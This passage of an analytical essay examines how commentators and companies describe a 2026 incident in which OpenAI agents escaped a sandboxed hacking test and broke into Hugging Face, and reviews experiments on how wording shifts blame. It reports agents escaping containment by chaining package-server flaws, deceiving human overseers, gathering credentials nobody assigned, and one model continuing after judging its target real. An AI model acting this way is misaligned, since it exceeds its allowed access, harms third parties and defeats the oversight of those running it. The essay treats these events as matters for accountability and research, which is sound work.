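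Khlaaf objected in the PBS interview that the investigators had relied on the agents' messages and chain of thought, without the system logs, and had speculated from too little evidence. The caution is reasonable. Anthropic backed away from its first explanation of its own incidents, which shows that a model's written reasoning can mislead even its developer. But the objection concerns the agents' motives, and it does little to weaken the finding that hundreds of them took part, which Hugging Face's recovered records strongly support.

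### Patel's "civilizations"

The argument became much more intense when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel retold the August reports in his essay *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*. He described three successive civilizations of agents and compared two of the coordinators to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. He also wrote of "brave comrades" and called the end of an agent's run a death.

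Parmy Olson, in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects that neither report had used the word "civilization". She calls it "unspeak", the critic Steven Poole's term for words that slip an argument into a description, such as "collateral damage" for dead civilians. A reader who accepts "civilization" assumes motives and a society that no one has shown to exist. Olson also dislikes "labs", because it makes companies raising billions of dollars sound like scientific institutes. She concludes that the danger is real but that the failures were human.

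The neuroscientist Anil Seth accused Patel of treating software as if it were human. Seth wrote that agents follow their code "just as water finds its way down a slope", as quoted in Axios. According to Gizmodo, he also worried that describing AI in human terms distracts from OpenAI's lax sandboxing and could persuade people that AI systems are conscious and deserve legal rights.

In a reply added to his essay, Patel wrote that if he met an alien species that behaved this way, he would call its collective a civilization without hesitation. He saw no value in avoiding the language of intention for behavior that, as Gizmodo quotes him, is "impossible to make sense of" without it. Olson quotes the same passage with "difficult" instead of "impossible", which is easier to defend.

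Patel has a point about intention. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, who helped him with the essay but did not take part in the investigation, told Axios that it is "extremely hard" to discuss the incident without human terms. Olson's column supports Mallen's claim, since she opens it by writing that the agents "deceived their human overseers". Sean Goedecke explains in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* why this may be harmless. A chess program has no feelings, but "it is trying to protect its king" explains a move better than an account of the arithmetic does. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this the "intentional stance", which means treating something as if it had aims because this helps to predict it, without deciding whether it really has them.

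By that test, Seth's comparison with water is a poor guide, because water doesn't stop at a property line and some agents did. One wrote that the attack was "clearly unethical" and declined to join. Someone who expected the agents to behave like water would not have predicted that, or known to ask why some agents stopped and others didn't.

The intentional stance supports only words that help predict behavior, such as "searched", "planned" and "concealed". "Brave" and "death" add feelings for which nobody has evidence, and "civilization" is a poor fit for a group that lasted less than a week. "Civilization" also hides how similar most of the agents were. Salvaggio describes the "1,200 agents" as one model run 1,200 times, which is right for about 95% of them. He adds that a thousand copies may give a thousand chances to catch a mistake, or may make the same mistake a thousand times. Readers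 who imagine a thousand separate citizens would probably expect more disagreement than there was.

Instead of "sacrifice," Patel could easily have written that some agents risked failing their own tasks, or ended their runs early, to get information for the others. That is just as surprising, and readers can accept it without believing anything about an agent's inner life.

### An open door and a rogue

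"They escaped because someone left the door open", Klonick wrote of the models. "Congress should regulate the door." Her comparison doesn't match OpenAI's account or her own summary, which mentions a previously unknown vulnerability. OpenAI says that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents got out by combining previously unknown flaws in the package server.

The defect is a weaker excuse than it seems, because engineers can assume that a system has flaws they don't know about. Saxe suggested in Scientific American that OpenAI should have found a way to disconnect the test environment from the outside world, though he acknowledged that he didn't know the details of the setup. The agents also got out more than once. When OpenAI restarted its hacking tests in July, it already knew that agents had taken control of the package server. It fixed the flaw it had found but kept the server connected.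 Klonick's phrase is therefore nearly accurate for July, though it is wrong about May.

It fits Anthropic's incidents better, because the internet connection really was open in those cases, which the public learned the day after her article appeared. But the open connection doesn't explain why Claude Opus 4.7 continued after writing that its target was real.

People use "rogue" in at least four senses. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, rejected the word in Scientific American: "It was asked to do something, and it did it." Oliver Buckley of Loughborough University said in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to OpenAI / Hugging Face incident* that the model had not gone rogue "in the sci-fi sense". Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, accepted the word for behavior that went far beyond what OpenAI intended. The Foundation for American Innovation's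 *On the Loose* (2026) used it because the agents acted without any person's knowledge or approval. Samuel Hammond, whom Alexander cites, reserves it for an AI that has left its developer's servers and is working to evade human control.

| Meaning of "rogue" | Does the Hugging Face intrusion fit? |
|---|---|
| Did something its developer clearly did not intend | Yes |
| Acted without any person's knowledge or approval | Yes, for the attack on Hugging Face |
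| Left its developer's servers to evade human control | No; the agents reached other systems, but the models kept running on OpenAI's computers |
| Rebelled, or had malicious aims of its own | No evidence of it |

Woodward and Hobbhahn therefore disagree less than it appears, but later findings weakened Woodward's reason. He spoke before the investigators reported that the instructions had ruled out every approach except one. The agents did something other than what they were asked to do. Newport made a similar mistake when he wrote that getting around internet restrictions was what such systems are "designed to do", because OpenAI had designed the test to see whether the agents could attack an assigned target.

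Enrique Fernández-Macías, a researcher on work and technology, goes further than Woodward. He takes agency to be the capacity to originate one's own goals, and in *The Hugging Face Incident and the Future of Work* (2026) he argues that the intrusion shows these systems have none, because the agents went to absurd lengths for goals that people had given them. Real agents, he writes, would have questioned the tasks or "tried to break their containment in order to be free". He attributes the few refusals to statistical variation, since copies of the same models refused in some runs and joined in others.

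Fernández-Macías is right that the attack grew out of assigned work, which is the best reason to avoid "rogue" in a headline. But his test assumes that anything with goals of its own would want freedom, which is a very human idea. The distinction between assigned and adopted goals also became less clear during the intrusion. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. Nobody had assigned them to do this. It may still have been a by-product of training rather than a goal in his sense, but the result was the same for the owner of the credentials.

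### Cause, intention and responsibility

Much of the dispute comes from conflating what caused the intrusion, who intended it, and who is accountable for it.

The intrusion had several causes. The agents issued the commands, and OpenAI set up the test and let it continue after an alert. JFrog's software had flaws, and Hugging Face had weaknesses too, including an account with far too much access. If any one of these had been different, the attack might have failed or never begun. A writer who says that the agents broke in names one cause without denying that OpenAI's decisions were another.

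It is harder to say who intended the attack. Nobody at OpenAI aimed to break into Hugging Face. The agents planned the attack, divided up the work and discussed whether it was within their task, which is what intention usually looks like from outside. Philosophers haven't settled whether this is intention in the full sense, but a reporter can write that the agents looked for passwords without answering that question.

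Responsibility belongs to whoever could have prevented the harm and can be made to repair it. A model has no money to compensate a victim, and a fine will not deter it. OpenAI deactivated the research prototype as a precaution, not as a punishment. The company is therefore responsible, however much of the hacking the models did by themselves. Similarly, in many places a dog's owner has to pay when it bites a stranger, even if the dog acted by itself and the owner did not intend the bite.

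In Goedecke's hypothetical example, a group of overenthusiastic OpenAI interns hacks Hugging Face for their summer project. Everyone would blame OpenAI, and nobody would first have to argue that interns have no minds. The comparison is imperfect because a court could also punish the interns. It can't punish a model, so the company's share of the responsibility is, if anything, larger.

This answers the worry that Khlaaf expressed most sharply. She called talk of autonomy "a convenient framing" that lets OpenAI "absolve themselves of any responsibility", as quoted in AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*. The framing may well have that effect on the public, which experiments on wording and blame can test. But it fails as an argument, because a company that says it can't fully control its model is admitting that it ran the model anyway. Khlaaf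 made the same point in the PBS interview, saying that anyone who truly believed the models had intent would not deploy them as OpenAI did. She also compared the incident to a nuclear accident. A reactor can run out of control without being intelligent, and its operator is still at fault.

The unknown flaws affect how much blame OpenAI deserves, but not whether it is accountable. Imagine two companies whose models escape through the same hidden defect. One notices within an hour and stops the test, while the other sees an alert and continues the test for two weeks. Both owe the victim an explanation and repairs, but the second has behaved much worse. OpenAI's conduct after June 27 was closer to the second company's.

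The result may differ under criminal law, if Hutchins is right that the offense requires knowledge. Khlaaf suspects a double standard, and says that a lone researcher whose self-spreading program escaped a poor sandbox would be "in a lot of trouble". But prosecution is only one way to hold a company responsible, and fifteen state attorneys general used what the models did as a reason to hold OpenAI to account. *The Great Misalignment* (Gravestein, 2026) reports that they wrote to Altman in August that the hack showed OpenAI was unable or unwilling to ensure the safety of its products. They said that it posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm" and told the company to preserve the evidence.

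## Experiments on how wording changes blame and understanding

Khlaaf worries that talk of autonomy lets OpenAI escape blame, which is partly a prediction about how readers will react. Others share this worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research overview, warns that companies could evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent", and Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, asked whether to stop talking about faulty models as if they were people. Psychologists can test such predictions by giving different people different accounts of the same event. The best-known experiments of this kind concern an ordinary accident.

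### "She toppled the candle"

Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 Stanford students a short story about a Mrs. Smith who accidentally starts a fire in a restaurant. Some students read that "she toppled the candle", and others that "the candle toppled". Both versions named Mrs. Smith and described her reaching for a burning napkin when the candle fell. Students who read the first version blamed her more, rating her blame at 4.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.0 for the others. They also thought she should pay more of the $1,500 damage, $935 compared with $689.

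In a second experiment, 179 students first learned how much blame an independent panel had given Mrs. Smith. The wording still affected the dollar amount, which was $731 in one version and $578 in the other.

The third experiment used a real event, the 2004 Super Bowl halftime show, which ended with Janet Jackson's breast exposed on national television. The 589 participants read either that Justin Timberlake "tore part of the bodice" or that "part of the bodice tore". The first group gave him 39% of the blame and the second 30%. The first group also proposed fining him 53% more on average, although more than half of all the proposed fines were zero. The wording made a difference even among people who watched a video of the moment.

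Most of the blame that Timberlake avoided in the second version went to chance, whose share rose from 34% to 43%. Jackson's share did not change. If readers treat companies the same way, a sentence such as "A faulty test environment led to a security incident" would lead them to put more of the blame on bad luck, not on somebody else.

But readers may have good reason to respond to wording. *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?* reports an experiment in which people watched someone cause damage and then described it. Those who thought the damage was intentional were more likely to make the person the subject of the verb. So a witness's wording is evidence of what they think happened, though wording is much weaker evidence when the writer is a company describing its own accident.

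Fausey and Boroditsky also did not compare active with passive sentences. "The candle toppled" does not indicate that anyone caused the fall, but OpenAI's passive statement that safeguards "were intentionally not enabled" implies that somebody made a decision. The study therefore provides little evidence about how readers interpret sentences like OpenAI's.

Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022), in *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, repeated the two restaurant experiments with a large American sample and with Croatian students. They reproduced the original results in English. In Croatian, the wording had a smaller effect on blame and none on money. Posavec, in *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, extended the Croatian work to other accidents and found that wording affected blame for only some of them and fines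 for none. The English result is well supported for a restaurant fire, but the effect may not be the same, or the same size, for every kind of incident.

### Putting the AI in Mrs. Smith's place

Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, came closest to testing the dispute over "the AI did it". They wrote a story about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in the hospital. One version made the AI the subject of the sentences, and the other presented it as an instrument. The 122 students in the final sample rated each party's responsibility from 1 to 100. Across both versions, they rated the company 70, the AI 49 and the patients 43.

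These averages did not differ between the two versions, but Petersen and Almor argue that averages are a poor guide here because many students gave answers such as 0, 50 or 100. They used a statistical model that accounted for each student's experience with AI. In that model, students held the company less responsible when the AI was the subject, and those with little experience of AI also held the AI more responsible.

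Petersen and Almor overstate their result when they conclude that such language "can cause even experienced individuals to fail to hold AI companies accountable". The effect on judgments of the company only just passed the usual test of statistical significance, in a model they chose after comparing several. Their "experienced" students were mostly first- and second-year undergraduates who had rated their own experience above the average of 20 out of 100. With about 60 people per version, the experiment could reliably detect only fairly large differences. The result supports Khlaaf's worry, but it needs to be repeated with a much larger sample before anyone relies on it.

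In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a much larger sample and found that human-like language had almost no effect. They surveyed 718 Americans before and after having them read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest what to watch or buy. Half of the texts used human-like language. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The plain texts about recommendation systems also made companies the subject of sentences more often.

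Participants answered questions about responsibility for harm, loss of control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues used a method that can provide evidence of no difference, which is more informative than failing to find a difference. With both technologies combined, the evidence favored no meaningful difference on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. A separate group of 97 people who read openly alarming articles about AI came away with a worse view of its effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. This suggests that one reading session can change some opinions.

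However, it did not change how that group ranked the responsibility of users and developers. This weakens the comparison because the results for the alarming articles don't show that the measure of responsibility was sensitive enough to detect a change. Participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI from most to least responsible, so someone who came to blame the developer half as much might still have ranked it first. For texts about language models alone, the evidence favored no change in the developer's responsibility but was inconclusive for the user's and the AI's.

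The two experiments also varied the wording of different texts. Hou and colleagues varied the language of general explainers, then asked about harms in separate scenarios. Petersen and Almor varied the account of the harm itself, which is the wording a company chooses when it writes a disclosure. It is quite possible that reading about models that "think" does not affect how people judge a later accident, but the wording of the accident report does.

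### Moving responsibility from the user to the builder

An older experiment suggests that describing AI in human terms may increase the blame placed on some people. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500, and the sellers and the press often wrote as if the software had painted it alone. For *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, Epstein, Levine and colleagues (2020) based a story on the sale. Some participants read about an artist who used AI as a tool, and others read about an AI artist that acted on its own. The sample was about 320, judging from the published statistics.

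Participants who read about the AI artist assigned more responsibility to the AI and to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm, and less to the human artist who had used the AI. They divided money the same way, whether it was a prize or a fine. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that the two stories differed in how independently the AI behaved as well as in the words used for it, so the wording may not have caused these differences.

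In the espionage campaign of 2025, the hackers were the users and Anthropic was the builder. If the finding about art applies here, calling the campaign "AI-orchestrated" could have shifted some responsibility from the hackers to Anthropic, the opposite of what critics of such language usually fear. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had built the models and was also running them, so it had no separate user to share the blame with, although Irregular was a supplier in the tests it built.

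### Whether blame on the machine spares the company

Much of the evidence conflicts with the assumption behind Khlaaf's worry, that people have a limited amount of blame to hand out. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people on harm from automated decisions. Participants put a lot of blame on both the designers and the users. How much they blamed the machine depended mainly on whether they thought a machine can be blamed at all, and those who did blamed it as much as the people. When the system gave a clearly discriminatory reason for its decision, participants blamed the designers and users more, but not the machine. The studies show that many people can blame a machine and its makers together, but they did not vary how a company described the harm.

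In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) used a story closer to the incidents of 2026. A user tells an AI to make money, and the AI does it by hacking bank accounts. Fifty participants rated blame on a scale from 0 to 100, giving the AI 78 and the user 45. People evidently consider who chose the method when they assign blame, since participants in a second study who read that the user had ordered the hacking gave the user 87 and the AI 47.

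Carro and Lagnado then added a developer that had either skipped security tests or ignored the results. Ratings of the AI hardly changed, but ratings of the user fell. Participants judged the developer about as harshly for ignoring a warning as for skipping the tests, though the user's behavior also differed between the two scenarios. If the public reasons like this, OpenAI may not have lost much more goodwill by continuing its tests after an alert in June than it would have if there had been no alert, although a security specialist would see a large difference between the two.

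In their last study, Carro and Lagnado kept the AI's actions the same but described it as two parts, a language model that planned and a tool that carried out the plan. When the user had asked only for money, blame on the user was 28, compared with 50 among earlier participants who had read about a single system. Participants did not have to divide a fixed total of blame. A disclosure that lists several models, a test harness, a package server and a supplier may be more accurate than one that mentions only "our AI", but it may also reduce the blame each party receives. This is a guess, because the study found reduced blame for a user, not a lab.

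Courts often divide fault into percentages, so any share given to an AI leaves less for the other parties. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where AI had caused harm, such as by deleting a business's data. They divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI. Just over a third of the participants gave the AI some fault in at least one case. The researchers then told all the participants that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

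Three participants first assigned 10% of the blame to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. When they reassigned the AI's share, one gave all of it to the company, and another increased the other three shares proportionally. The third ended with 25% for the victim, 30% for the company and 45% for the user, which lowered the company's share by 10 percentage points.

In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share of the blame moved to the user or the victim. Using that figure to measure misplaced blame assumes that the AI's whole share belongs with the company, which is debatable. In 27% of cases, the user or victim gained more blame than they would have if the other parties' shares had all grown in proportion, which is a stricter test. Nguyen and colleagues had no group that answered twice without the new instruction, so some of those people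 may simply have changed their minds. The possibility that blame shifts this way should still interest a company in the position of Hugging Face, which had admitted security failures of its own.

| Study | What changed | How people answered | What happened to the people behind the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | AI described as a tool or as an independent artist | Ratings, and a division of money | Less responsibility for the user, more for the builder |
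| Petersen and Almor | AI as the doer or as an instrument | Separate ratings | Average for the company unchanged; less responsibility in a statistical model |
| Hou and colleagues | Human-like or plain language in general explainers | Ranking of three parties | No meaningful change for the developer |
| Carro and Lagnado | A careless developer added to the story | Separate ratings | Less blame for the user |
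| Nguyen and colleagues | The AI removed as a possible culprit | Shares of 100% | Some of the AI's share went to the user or victim instead of the company |

The findings conflict partly because researchers ask about blame in different ways. When participants rate each party separately, they can give both the company and the machine a 90. When they divide 100% of the blame, giving more to the machine leaves less for the company. Separate ratings are a better model of public anger, and divided blame is a better model of a lawsuit. Saying "the AI did it" could therefore help a lab in front of a jury even if its reputation stayed about the same. Nobody has directly tested whether both happen together.

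### Companies' notices and news reports

Research on real disclosures mostly concerns notices to customers after a data breach. Zou and colleagues (2019) analyzed 161 of these notices in *You 'Might' Be Affected*. The notices were long and required advanced reading skills. Many companies obscured or played down the chance that the recipient was affected, often with words like "may" and "might". The notices tended to bury their advice in long paragraphs and rarely explained which step was most urgent.

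A company that is still investigating can honestly write "may", but a recipient can't distinguish that company from one that knows the answer and would rather not give it. Zou and colleagues studied the notices, not their readers, so their analysis doesn't show how many people misunderstood or ignored a notice because of its wording.

A later experiment by Zou and several co-authors, published in 2024, measured whether 1,386 people changed passwords that had been exposed in breaches. Some read about what could happen if they kept the password, some got instructions for changing it, some got both, and a control group got neither. Those who got both were slightly more likely than the control group to change the password. Clear writing therefore helps, but a company shouldn't assume that a clear notice has made its customers safe.

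Flusberg, Donnelly and colleagues (2026) gave people news reports about two opposed parties and varied which one the report called the victim. Readers tended to support the party called the victim, though not under all conditions. This would suggest that in July 2026 it mattered whether reporters called Hugging Face the victim of OpenAI's models or OpenAI's partner, as OpenAI's own title did. But the reports in the experiment concerned conflicts between people, including allegations of sexual assault, and readers may not sympathize with a software company in the same way.

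These experiments all used whole stories, reports or notices, so they don't measure how much a headline like "The First Large-Scale Cyberattack by AI" misleads someone who reads no further. Individual misleading headlines are easy to find, but there doesn't appear to be a systematic study of the coverage after July 2026, or a count of how often the press named the company, the model or neither.

### What the public thought after the incidents

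The polling company YouGov asked the British public who bears the most responsibility when AI systems get into other organizations' computers during internal testing. A majority (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the AI. Another 14% chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8% the government or regulators, and 7% the company whose systems the AI had entered, while 14% didn't know.

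These answers add up to 99%, so either the AI itself wasn't an option or almost nobody picked it. We can't tell from the poll whether people also blame the AI, but "rogue AI" headlines had not persuaded most Britons to excuse the companies. In the same poll, 64% wanted companies to be legally liable for damage their AI causes, and only 24% favored industry self-regulation and voluntary codes.

The poll result fits the experiments reasonably well. Petersen and Almor's students also put the company first, whichever version they had read. Wording may change a company's share of responsibility, but it didn't come close to moving the company out of first place in either case. The poll's option combined building and deploying, though, so it doesn't show how people would divide responsibility between a lab such as Anthropic and a supplier such as Irregular.

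The share of Americans who said they were angry about AI also rose, from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*. The second survey came within weeks of the first disclosures, but the surveys were almost two years apart, and people had many other reasons to be angry, including jobs. Without a survey from early July 2026, there is no way to tell how much of the rise came from the break-ins.

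### A test of a real disclosure

No published experiment appears to have tested a frontier lab's actual disclosure of a security incident, though one would not be hard to run. Researchers could take OpenAI's post of July 21 and write three versions with the same facts. The first would open with "our models broke into Hugging Face", the second would open with the flaw in the test environment, and the third would make OpenAI the subject of each sentence about a decision someone there made. Some participants would read the whole post and others only its title and first paragraph. The researchers would need about 400 readers for each version to detect a difference less than half the size of the one in the restaurant story.

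Researchers should ask participants to rate separately how much blame the lab, the models, the supplier and the victim deserve, then to divide 100% of the blame among them. They should also ask factual questions, such as whose systems the models entered, whether they copied data, and which company noticed first, and ask them again a week later. The factual questions matter most because people can reasonably disagree about how much blame OpenAI deserves, but not about whether Hugging Face stopped the intruder before OpenAI knew about the intrusion.
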